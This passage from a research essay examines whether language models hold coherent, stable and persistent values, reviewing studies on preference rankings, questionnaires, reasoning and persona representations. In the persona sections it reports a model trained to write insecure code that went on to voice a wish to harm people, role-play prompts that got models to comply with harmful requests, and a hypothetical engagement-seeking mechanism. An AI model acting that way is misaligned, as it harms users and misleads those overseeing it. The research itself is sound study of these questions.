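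Ladders made of sums of money would avoid both problems, because no model is needed to rank $500 above $100. The researchers excluded them because they wanted to vary quality, not quantity. Including them as a control would show how often models reverse an order that is beyond dispute.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Another line of evidence comes from mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

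error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. One model answers 13 every time, so its bias is 3, its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0. Another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Its average is correct, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 9. Both models have an average squared error of 9, but only the first makes a consistent mistake. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used probabilities to split error into bias and variance in an equivalent way.

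Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". This differs from coherence among preferences because it compares repeated answers to the same question, not answers to different questions. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the Anthropic paper shifts between this technical meaning and the ordinary one.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge exams, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. To study the effect of size, they used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and sorted the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty. On easy questions, larger models' errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions,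 the variance share stayed about the same or rose with size, although this trend was noisy.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when its answers vary less. Suppose a small model has an error of 9, with 6 from bias and 3 from variance, and a larger one has an error of 3, with 1 from bias and 2 from variance. The larger model varies less, but variance makes up two thirds of its error, compared with one third for the small model. Something similar happened when the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimization procedure step by step. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, though a person who relies on such a system would still prefer the larger one.

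All this is indirect evidence about values, because bias is measured against a correct answer, which a chemistry question has but a choice between a kayak and a horse does not. Mistakes also reveal little about what somebody wants. A darts player who misses in every direction still wants to hit the bullseye, and one who always misses to the left probably has a faulty throw rather than a preference for the left side. Similarly, a model might give five different wrong answers about a molecule and still always prefer honesty to flattery.

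Some of the safety questions come closer to testing values. The open-ended versions had no target answer, so the researchers converted the responses into numerical representations of their meaning and measured the spread. Questions that drew longer reasoning also drew more varied answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample. But these answers could differ in detail or emphasis while taking the same position, so the spread doesn't measure how often the preference changed.

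### Questionnaires and model size

Personality questionnaires can be used to test coherence without needing correct answers. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. They varied the prompt in 1,250 ways by combining short biographies, such as one of a person who likes remodelling homes, with different instructions and response formats. They measured *internal consistency*, which is high if scores on items about the same trait rise and fall together. For example, a prompt that makes a model agree that it is talkative should also make it agree that it enjoys parties.

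Among models trained to follow instructions, reliability rose with size. It went from acceptable to excellent between the smallest and largest versions of both Flan-PaLM and Llama 2-Chat, but improved only modestly from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o. Base models did not become more reliable with size. The average correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait rose from 0.69 in Flan-PaLM with 8 billion parameters to 0.90 with 540 billion, but was about zero in Llama 2 base models of every size. Size therefore seems to help only after post-training, at least in these older models.

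But internal consistency measures how a model's answers vary together, so if a model ignored the biographies and gave identical answers to every prompt, there would be no variation to correlate. A high score shows that a model plays each character coherently, but its own answers may still change with the prompt. This helps explain how Trhlik and colleagues' most capable model could also be the most sensitive to the task.

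Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested how much models' answers vary when questions are reordered. They gave models of up to 685 billion parameters 71 questionnaire items in 250 random orders, keeping earlier questions and answers in the input. They set the temperature to zero in the main tests. Larger models' answers varied less, which agrees with the earlier study, but even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3.

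That amount of movement seems modest for a single item, although it would matter if a test compared two models whose averages were close. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour, but their results don't establish this, since variability fell with size and they didn't test other architectures. Two of their findings still weaken the case that size will solve the problem. Rewording the items significantly increased variability only in models with at least 50 billion parameters, of which there were four. Questions rewritten to suit language models were also about as unstable as the originals, so confusion over items about human moods doesn't fully explain the instability.

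A model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered questions as different personas, three times each. Differences between personas accounted for 82.5% of the variance in its answers, but 29.5% of pairs of answers to identical prompts still differed. A researcher who compared only one answer from each of two contexts could mistake this variation for an effect of the context.

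### Does reasoning make choices more consistent?

Ajayi and colleagues found more monotonic curves with reasoning in five of six models, while Hägele and colleagues found less consistent errors when models reasoned for longer. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies addressed different questions. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and also told the model to take its time, whereas Hägele and colleagues mostly observed how long models happened to reason.

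The length of a model's reasoning is partly a sign of difficulty. Students who spend the longest on an exam question are often unsure of the answer, but the extra time didn't necessarily make them unsure. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment can't support its conclusion because it groups questions by the number of reasoning tokens that models used. Hägele and colleagues partly anticipated this by comparing longer and shorter responses to the same question. The longer responses had a higher variance share but similar accuracy. Uncertainty on a particular attempt could still have caused both the long reasoning and the unusual answer.

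When Hägele and colleagues instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This experiment is closer to switching reasoning on, and its results weakly support the same conclusion as the ladders. Averaging several attempts reduced variance more reliably, in proportion to the number of attempts. The researchers think larger budgets may help in a similar way, by letting a model find and correct its errors.

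The questionnaire results are harder to reconcile. Tosato and colleagues also compared models with and without reasoning. Reasoning generally made answers more variable, but most GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models became more certain of the answer they finally gave. Reasoning probably moves the randomness to an earlier stage, where the model writes different justifications on different runs, and these make different answers look obvious.

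Temperature may explain why the ladders did not show this. Tosato and colleagues ran their reasoning test at 0.6, which lets the justification vary, while Ajayi and colleagues used zero, which mostly fixes the justification for a given question. Many people use models at temperatures above zero, so the gain from reasoning on the ladders may be smaller in ordinary use. Repeating the ladder experiment at 0.6, with and without reasoning and with enough trials to average out chance drops, would show whether the gain remains.

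## Can preferences be coherent and still unstable?

Preferences can be coherent and still unstable. Marta ranks soup above salad above a burger when she eats alone, and reverses that order on Fridays. Each ranking is coherent, but her preferences change with the occasion. Coherence, stability and persistence are logically independent, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Much of the apparent conflict between the scaling results and the context results comes from treating them as evidence about the same property.

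### One ranking for each context and time

Let R(c, t) be the ranking that a chooser shows in context c at time t. For a model with weights wₜ, outcome x stands above y in R(c, t) if the model picks x more than half the time:

P(x ≻ y | wₜ, c) > ½

The three properties then have simple definitions:

- Preferences are coherent in context c at time t if R(c, t) contains no cycle.
- They are stable at time t if R(c, t) is the same in every context under consideration.
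- They persist in context c if R(c, t) is the same at the earlier and the later time.

These are all-or-nothing versions of properties that researchers usually measure by degree. R also does not include the strength of a preference, so R stays the same if a preference only weakens.

Stricter definitions of coherence take the strength of preferences into account. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, sets out several. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires only that if a chooser picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it also picks x over z at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires such a chooser to pick x over z at least as often as it picks x over y or y over z, whichever is more frequent. The way a language model works doesn't guarantee either condition, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language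 Models* (2026) treats conditions of this kind as restrictions to test.

The table shows six imaginary versions of Marta, one for each combination of properties where some hold and others fail. A is soup, B is salad and C is a burger. "Loop" means she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and "reverse loop" means she makes the opposite choices.

| Properties that hold | March, alone | March, Fridays | September, alone | September, Fridays |
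| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence and stability | A-B-C | A-B-C | C-B-A | C-B-A |
| Coherence and persistence | A-B-C | C-B-A | A-B-C | C-B-A |
| Coherence only | A-B-C | C-B-A | B-A-C | C-A-B |
| Stability and persistence | loop | loop | loop | loop |
| Stability only | loop | loop | reverse loop | reverse loop |
| Persistence only | loop | reverse loop | loop | reverse loop |

The Marta in the fourth row makes the same inconsistent choices every day. No ranking fits them, but a waiter who knows her habits could predict each one.

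### How three coherent rankings can produce a cycle

Suppose a model has to decide whether a small donation should go to flood relief (A), an animal shelter (B) or a library (C). It ranks them differently in each of three writing tasks:

| Task | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News article | A-B-C | A | B | A |
| Reddit post | B-C-A | B | B | C |
| School essay | C-A-B | A | C | C |
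| All tasks pooled | none | A, by 2 to 1 | B, by 2 to 1 | C, by 2 to 1 |

Each of the three rankings is coherent. But a researcher who pools the answers across tasks will find that the language model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and she might conclude that its preferences are incoherent. If she fits a Thurstonian model with equal variances, the best fit gives all three charities the same mean, as if the language model had no preference among them.

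In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections, where a majority can contradict itself even if every voter is consistent. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) uses this effect to represent intransitive choices by taking a majority vote over several transitive choice models.

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model's answers as the weighted sum of many perspectives. If that is right, repeated samples combine several rankings even in a single context. Perspectives that are each coherent could then produce a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

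### Orderly averages can hide differences

Pooled choices can also look orderly when the contexts disagree. Add a food bank (D), and suppose the model now has these rankings:

- news article: B-A-C-D
- Reddit post: A-C-B-D
- school essay: A-B-D-C

The pooled choices favour A over B, B over C and C over D by two to one, and are unanimous about every other pair. They fit the ranking A-B-C-D and even satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. But the model reverses one pair of this ranking in each of the three tasks, so a researcher who reported it as the model's values would misdescribe its preferences in all three.

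Averaging can remove real contradictions too. Suppose the model picks the charity whose letter comes first in the alphabet, with one exception per task: C over A in the news article, D over B in the Reddit post and D over A in the school essay. Each exception creates a cycle. In the news article, for example, the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. When the researcher pools the tasks, every exception loses by two to one, so the average looks coherent even though the model's preferences are incoherent in every task.

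A simple sum can sometimes detect this. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A", so for any mixture of coherent rankings,

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2

In the three-charity example, the sum is ⅔ + ⅔ + ⅔ = 2, so coherent rankings could have produced the pooled cycle. In the example with one exception per task, the sum is 1 + 1 + ⅓ = 2⅓, so coherent rankings could not have produced the pooled choices, even though those choices contain no cycle. However, the test can't show whether the contexts agree, since the different rankings B-A-C-D, A-C-B-D and A-B-D-C pass it easily.

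The pooled ranking also depends on the mix of contexts. If 60% of the choices between the first three charities came from Reddit posts and 20% from each of the other tasks, the ranking would be B-C-A, without a cycle. The model would seem to have become coherent and to have reversed its preference between A and B, just because people used it for different things.

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options and interpreted a model that always answers "A" as indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* gives a narrower criterion: an indifferent model with no bias towards the first option splits its probability equally between the two labels. A model that always answers "A" behaves very differently from one that answers at random, but both average to 50%.

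That loss of information is acceptable if the goal is to rank outcomes, because the order of the options is not a reason to prefer either, whereas the task can be. If a language model always chose the shelter in Reddit posts and the library in school essays, and a researcher sampled both tasks equally, it would also choose each option 50% of the time. The Thurstonian model would treat this variation as noise, even though anyone who knew the task could predict every choice.

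### Which findings conflict?

The main results of Mazeika and colleagues concern coherence in one context, as do Autenrieth's study of teaching scenarios and the value ladders that Ajayi and colleagues built. These researchers did not pool different tasks, so averaging over tasks can't explain the order they found.

The work on response formats, writing tasks and earlier conversation examines stability. Mazeika and colleagues also measured it with their long programming task, in a check they call "value drift". The weights stayed the same throughout and only the input grew, although the term suggests change over time.

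Researchers have paid much less attention to persistence. Zhang and colleagues found differences between successive model releases, and the citizens' assembly experiment showed that people can deliberately change a model's preferences through further training. Capable models dislike reversals in their preferences, but this dislike is not evidence that the preferences persist.

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate the properties. One utility model can predict most of GPT-4o's choices in a bare questionnaire. Trhlik and colleagues found that many outcomes change rank between writing tasks in other language models. A single language model could show both patterns, as Marta does. These shifts are also consistent with GPT-4o's utilities staying stable after the programming task, because that task was irrelevant to the choices.

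The two studies conflict over how far the results generalize. Mazeika and colleagues present exchange rates as values that a model holds, which implies that they should carry over to other contexts. But the utility ratios that Trhlik and colleagues estimated did not carry over well. The later study is better evidence on this point because it changed something that could matter to the choice.

Findings about coherence also conflict. Held-out predictions improve with capability, but the share of value-ladder curves that never fall does not rise steadily with size. Context can't explain the difference, since both findings come from plain forced choices. They may differ because the winners of most pairs can be predicted even when there are many small reversals, while a single reversal is enough to fail a ladder curve. If so, larger models have better overall rankings but are not reliably more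 coherent in the details.

### Could capability increase both coherence and sensitivity?

A more capable language model might have preferences that are more coherent but less stable. It would make fewer random errors within a context, and it would respond to more of the relevant differences between contexts. Similarly, a new waiter might recommend the same dish to everyone and often mix up the orders, while an experienced one consistently recommends different dishes to families and to couples.

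Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly. The best available evidence comes from the five models that Trhlik and colleagues compared. In the table, the first two columns of results cover the choices between countries, and the last three cover the ranking of 50 outcomes.

| Model | Same country chosen in both option orders | Tests showing a difference between tasks | Rank comparisons showing a difference | Largest utility ratio divided by smallest (median) | Average change in rank |
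| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 15 of 60 | 12.0% | 1.69 | 2.7 places |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 22 of 60 | 17.4% | 2.15 | 1.5 places |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 21 of 60 | 29.4% | 2.33 | 3.0 places |
| Mistral Small 4 | 74% | 20 of 60 | 17.6% | 2.49 | 2.9 places |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 33 of 60 | 33.0% | 3.68 | 2.6 places |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, fits the hypothesis well. It was the most consistent when the options were reordered, a rough sign of low noise, and it showed the most differences between tasks. The two Llama models also fit on most measures, and comparing them is fairer because they come from the same company. Tang and colleagues likewise found that prompts could change the value rankings of larger models more easily.

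Qwen3 30B fits the pattern less well, since it was the least consistent across option orders but had the second-highest share of differences in rank. Claude's consistency also depended on the task. It chose the same country in both orders 92% of the time in the neutral context but only 72% in the Reddit post, slightly less often than Llama 3.1 8B did.

The last column of the table is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Outcomes moved about as far in Claude's rankings as in Llama 3.1 8B's, and least in Llama 3.3 70B's. Claude may show more significant differences mainly because its answers are less noisy, which makes a shift of the same size easier to detect.

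An experiment with Llama 3.3 70B shows how strong this effect can be. When Trhlik and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning, its consistency across option orders rose from 82% to 88%, and the number of significant differences between tasks rose from 22 to 41. That count would suggest that the model had become more sensitive to context, but at least one important shift halved. On matters of taste, switching from the neutral context to a vlog script reduced the model's lean towards the Global North by two places with reasoning and by only one without it.

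The average change in rank isn't a reliable measure either, because it includes noise as well as the effect of the task. Some of the change in Llama 3.1 8B's rankings is probably noise, so the task could still affect Claude's rankings more than Llama's. Researchers could check this by comparing how much each model's rankings change between two tasks with how much they change between two halves of the answers from one task.

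Free text provides weak evidence against the hypothesis. Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write 2,500 texts each, scored the texts for 11 emotions and personality traits, and ranked the models on each trait in every context. Claude's rank varied the least on average, by 2.9 places, compared with 3.2 for the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B. But the models' scores were so close that tiny differences could reorder them, and the traits describe how a text sounds more than what its writer prefers.

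*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares how often 30 models chose a long-term option over a short-term one in eight scenario framings. This share varied by more than 20 percentage points between framings for some models and barely changed for others. The paper calls the sensitivity "idiosyncratic" and notes that its direction can differ between model families. This suggests that each family's training affects how its models respond to a contextual cue, as well as how well they detect it. If models differed mainly in detection, we would expect those that detect the cue better to shift in the same direction.

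The hypothesis also predicts that more capable models should respond less to changes that carry no meaning. Consistent with this, Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects become rarer in larger models. But the rewording results of Tosato and colleagues conflict with the prediction, since only their larger models became significantly more variable.

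## Is it the weights, the conversation or the character that has values?

Suppose a model ranks outcomes one way in a news article and another way in a Reddit post. Whether "its" values changed depends on what "its" refers to. It could refer to the trained weights, a single running conversation, or the character that reappears from one conversation to the next, which are Smolin and Wilder's candidates for what holds a model's beliefs.

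| | Weights | Conversation | Character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What its values would be | Dispositions to choose in every possible context | The ranking it shows, given the text so far | Priorities that recur wherever the character appears |
| When it begins | When a training run ends | With its first input | Gradually, during training |
| When it ends | When someone retrains or deletes them | When nobody continues it | When no model presents it any more |
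| What would count as a change | Different choices in some context after retraining | A different ranking at a later turn | Different priorities across many later conversations |

If the weights had values, those values would be very unlike a person's. Weights determine how a model would choose in every context, including those nobody has tried. The weights of Llama 3.3 70B produce both the ranking it shows when playing Bernie Sanders and the one it shows when playing Donald Trump. If both rankings count as values of the weights, the weights value almost anything, given the right prompt.

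A conversation has a more definite ranking of preferences than the weights do, because its text so far is fixed. But a conversation can split in two if a user returns to the tenth turn and has the model answer again. The two conversations share their first nine turns, but one may go on to favour candour and the other tact, and both have an equal claim to be the original.

A character can outlast any conversation, and perhaps the weights too, if a company trains a new model to present the same character. But its boundaries are less clear than those of a conversation or a set of weights. If someone uses a system prompt to make the default assistant act as a strict editor, it is debatable whether the result is a new character or the same one in a different role.

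### The role-play view

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) deny that the network has any values. They describe a chatbot as a language model that continues a script. The script opens with a short description of a character, and the model adds what such a character would plausibly say. Each turn extends or overwrites the description, so the role can drift far from the one its designers intended.

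They call the underlying system a *simulator* and the characters it produces *simulacra*. A simulacrum can appear to have preferences, as Hamlet does, but the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions". On this view, someone who gets a polite chatbot to make threats has only steered the network to another character. The threats don't reveal the network's true wishes, because it has none.

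The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor knows the part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of 20 questions. A person answering the questions thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot can give consistent answers without ever having picked an object. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the reply may be a teapot. If she regenerates that reply, it may be a lamp, which fits the earlier answers equally well. They argue that the model similarly maintains a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than committing to one, and that the range narrows as the conversation continues.

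Values could work like the teapot. A model asked whether honesty or kindness matters more to it might confidently give an answer that it would have reversed on another run. Repeated sampling can detect this, and *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o answered consistently enough to show that many preferences are not like the teapot. But consistency doesn't refute the role-play view, because a simulator could produce the same character every time. The dispute is mainly about whether to attribute the choices to the weights, the conversation or the character.

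Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. They say it is unclear how well their account fits models after post-training, and that the distinction between simulator and simulacrum may no longer fully hold in those models. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) keeps the role-play view for conversational agents, but denies that they play a single, well-defined character fixed at the start of a dialogue. It also grants that when a post-trained assistant answers factual questions, there is little difference between playing a helpful assistant and being one. Something similar may be true of values. If a model plays an honest character in every conversation, it is hard to say what it lacks that a model with honest values has.

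### The assistant as a trained character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, develop this idea further in *The Persona Selection Model*. They agree that a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and add that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They are wary of ascribing values to the network, but think it is sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, just as readers discuss what a character in a novel wants.

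Marks and colleagues cite, as part of their evidence, a model that researchers trained to insert security flaws into code. The model also began to express a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. In their explanation, secretly writing unsafe code is something a malicious character would do, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character in general. If the training prompts explicitly ask for unsafe code, the code no longer suggests malice, and the broader change does not occur. Training on a narrow subject can therefore change many preferences at once, and the result depends on what the training examples imply about the character.

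In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three networks: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each network answer 240 questions in 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a hive. For each role, they averaged the network's internal activity as it answered. Each average is a point in a space with many dimensions, and they calculated the directions in which these points differed most.

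The main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles were arranged along it in much the same way in all three networks, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant lay near the consultants' end, about 3% of the range from the edge. Lu and colleagues then defined the *Assistant Axis* as the difference between the default assistant's average activity and that of the other roles.

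Moving the models' activity along this axis changed their behavior. Qwen, told to act as a debugger and asked its name, normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers pushed its activity away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Pushing activity toward the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with prompts that cast them as harmful characters. Without this push, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

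The axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues pushed two base models towards the assistant end of the axis and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer religious ones. Post-training apparently built the Assistant out of human types that the network could already represent, so the character may not have begun at any one moment.

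Ajayi and colleagues cite this kind of work as evidence that a persona is more than a mask, because it corresponds to stable internal representations. These representations are stable in the sense that the same directions appear across roles, networks and stages of training. The character's preferences may still change, because finding the same directions doesn't show that a model stays at the same position along them.

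### Does anything outside the character have preferences?

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on what lies behind the Assistant. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for purposes of its own. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, post-training might give the network a simple mechanism for choosing which character to present. If the training rewarded keeping users engaged, this mechanism could switch characters until one held the user's attention. The weights would then have a disposition to keep users engaged, even if none of the characters cared about engagement.

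To look for preferences outside the Assistant's voice, researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the model must solve a problem about dice. If it lands tails, it must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model continues the *user's* text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with the two sides of the coin swapped, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred. The base model it was built from typically gave each side about 50%.

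This is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the operating-system view, in which a post-trained network only predicts what a document would say next. But it doesn't show that the network has values of its own. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, or that the network may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. There is also a simpler explanation, because the example involves a harmful task and post-training may just have made the network less likely to produce any text that leads towards harm. Repeating the test with two harmless tasks that the model ranks far apart would help rule this out.

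Marks and colleagues also found cases where no preferences seemed to carry over. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats as plain text, without the usual dialogue format, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. They see this as evidence against the network having strong goals of its own. They remain unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and expect that much more post-training could weaken the account.

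### Does the character hold steady?

If the character has the values, it matters whether the model stays in character. Lu and colleagues tested this by simulating conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 in each of four areas, with another AI model playing the user. All three models they tested stayed in the usual range for the assistant during coding and writing help, but moved far towards the other end of the axis in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened whichever of three AI models played the user.

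It is less clear whether these shifts build up or just follow the subject. The content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before. That may be right, but messages in a therapy conversation resemble one another, so the latest one also reflects the earlier ones. A cleaner test would be to ask a coding question after 14 turns of emotional disclosure. If the model immediately returned to its usual position, that would suggest the drift was a temporary response to the subject rather than something that had built up.

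A position on the axis is not a set of values either. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the models a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The models complied more often when their first reply was further from the assistant end (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But models playing demons complied more often than models playing angels, even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant. We can tell from the distance that a model has left its usual character, but not which character it has moved to.

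The same researchers also kept the character stable by using software to stop the activity from falling below its typical level on the axis. This reduced harmful replies to role-based prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four tests of ability. The result slightly complicates the first candidate, because the same weights and text can lead to different choices depending on whether the software is used. A full description of what makes the choices would have to include any software that alters the computation.

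Assigned characters can be much steadier. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave six models descriptions of five patients from published case reports. Each model, playing a patient, wrote about eating-related situations and then completed a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 6. The researchers aimed for 50 independent runs for each patient at each of three description lengths. For five of the six models, the typical variation between runs was only 2% to 4% of the average score. For 30% of the combinations of question and condition, every run gave the same answer.

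In a second experiment, five of the models talked to a neutral interviewer for nine exchanges and completed the questionnaire three times during the conversation. Scores rose slightly in four models, by 0.08 to 0.22 points. So the characters hardly changed, either between conversations or within one.

However, the portrayals were consistent but inaccurate. The patient with the mildest symptoms had a true score of 2.64, but the models' answers gave her scores between 4.08 and 5.37. The models answered the questions about weight and body shape near the top of the scale for every patient. This probably accounts for some of the stability, because a score near the maximum has little room to vary. The interviewer also never disagreed with the patient, so the experiment didn't test whether the character would stay the same under pressure. A symptom questionnaire also reveals almost nothing about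 what a model would choose, and therefore about its values, because it only tests whether the model keeps reporting what its role implies.

However, they also found that the choice of model to play the patient accounted for 49% of the variation in scores, while the choice of patient accounted for 14%. If a company keeps a system prompt but replaces the weights, the prompt may therefore produce a noticeably different character.

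We also can't find out which candidate has the values by asking the model. ChatGPT told Shanahan and colleagues in 2023 that "I" could mean the instance in the current conversation or ChatGPT as a whole. More recent models also tend to accept whatever description of themselves the prompt gives. In one experiment, system prompts described five models as, for example, their weights, the current conversation or a character, and some of these descriptions contained deliberate contradictions. The models then rated how much they would like to switch to other descriptions. In 36 of 48 set-ups, models that already had a contradictory description gave it the highest rating on average.

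GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of this because they always preferred the description they had been given. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions, but sometimes made excuses for those in its own prompt. These ratings suggest that a prompt can make a model keep to a self-description for the length of a reply. They don't show that the description is true, or that a model given a new description would rank honesty and kindness differently.

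### One update, several answers

Suppose a company offers two services that run on the same model. For a publisher, its system prompt describes a strict editor, and for a hobby-writing site, it describes an encouraging coach. A tester repeatedly asks the model to choose between an honest reply and a kind one to somebody who has written a weak poem. She also asks without any system prompt, which produces the default assistant. The company then retrains the model, and she runs the same test again. The table shows how often the model chooses the honest reply. (These numbers are invented.)

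| System prompt | Old weights | New weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (default assistant) | 75% | 75% |
| Strict editor | 90% | 90% |
| Encouraging coach | 30% | 60% |

Before the update, a user who moves from the publisher's site to the hobby site sees honesty drop from 90% to 30%. The weights are the same on both sites, and the two conversations are separate, each with its own ranking, though she might say that the model's values have changed. If the editor and the coach are different characters, neither has changed. If both are the default assistant in different jobs, one character has shown two priorities, but it would show the same two tomorrow, so its values lack stability but haven't changed over time.

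It may be possible to tell which description fits better. Lu and colleagues sorted their models' answers by whether the model fully took on a role or still identified itself as an AI while adopting some of the role's traits. If a model playing a writing coach says it has taught poetry for 20 years, it looks like a new character, but if it says it is an AI that helps people write, it looks more like the assistant.

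After the update, "its values changed" has several answers:

- It is true of the weights, in the sense that the new ones lead to different choices in at least one context.
- It is false of a conversation that ended before the update. It could be true of one that began on the old weights and continued on the new ones.
- It is false of the default assistant and the editor, as far as this test can show.
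- It is true of the coach, who used to put kindness first and now puts honesty first.

If the coach is only the default assistant in another job, the third answer needs a qualification, because the assistant behaves differently in that job. Someone could also dispute the last answer by using an idea that Ajayi and colleagues mention, that a person whose values change radically becomes, in a meaningful sense, a different person. If putting kindness first was part of what made the coach that character, the update replaced the coach rather than changing its values.

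It is also possible that no character changed. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can present Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If a company trains the network to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the network might learn to present an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, in which case the denial would be sincere.

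The coach's 60% could come about in the same way. Perhaps the new weights respond to the coach prompt with the old coach in half of all conversations and with the editor in the other half:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90% = 60%

Both characters would have the same priorities as before, and only the network's way of selecting between them would have changed. To check, the tester could ask about many poems within each conversation. If the coach itself has changed, about 60% of the replies in most conversations should be honest. If the network is switching between characters, the share should be near 30% in about half the conversations and near 90% in the rest. This test works only if the model keeps to one character throughout each conversation, and the drift that Lu and colleagues observed gives some reason to doubt that it does.

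## People also construct preferences: does the question hold for them?

People construct many of their preferences while choosing, yet we still describe them as keeping or changing their values. For example, Marta orders soup when she is alone and a burger on Fridays, but her friends can still sensibly say that she is as honest as she was ten years ago. The same may be true of language models, but it doesn't follow from the human case alone.

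People also construct preferences in context, yet it still seems meaningful to ask whether a person's values have stayed the same. Context-dependent preferences alone therefore don't seem to make the question meaningless. But the question may still not make sense for language models, because they may lack whatever makes it sensible for people. To judge whether models share it, we need to know how inconsistent people's preferences are and what keeps their values coherent despite that inconsistency.

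### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average winnings were almost the same, at $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose a bet from each pair, spent about an hour on other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

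If a person's preferences come from a single ranking, she should ask a higher price for the bet she chose than for the one she rejected. Students choosing between a safe bet and a long shot picked the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time.

Carelessness can't explain this. Suppose each student had one true preference per pair and sometimes slipped when choosing or pricing. Let p be the probability that the true preference is for the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic used the observed frequencies to solve for p(1 − p) and got values between 0.27 and 0.32 across three experiments, but p(1 − p) can never be larger than 0.25. They suggest instead that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually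 by too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point.

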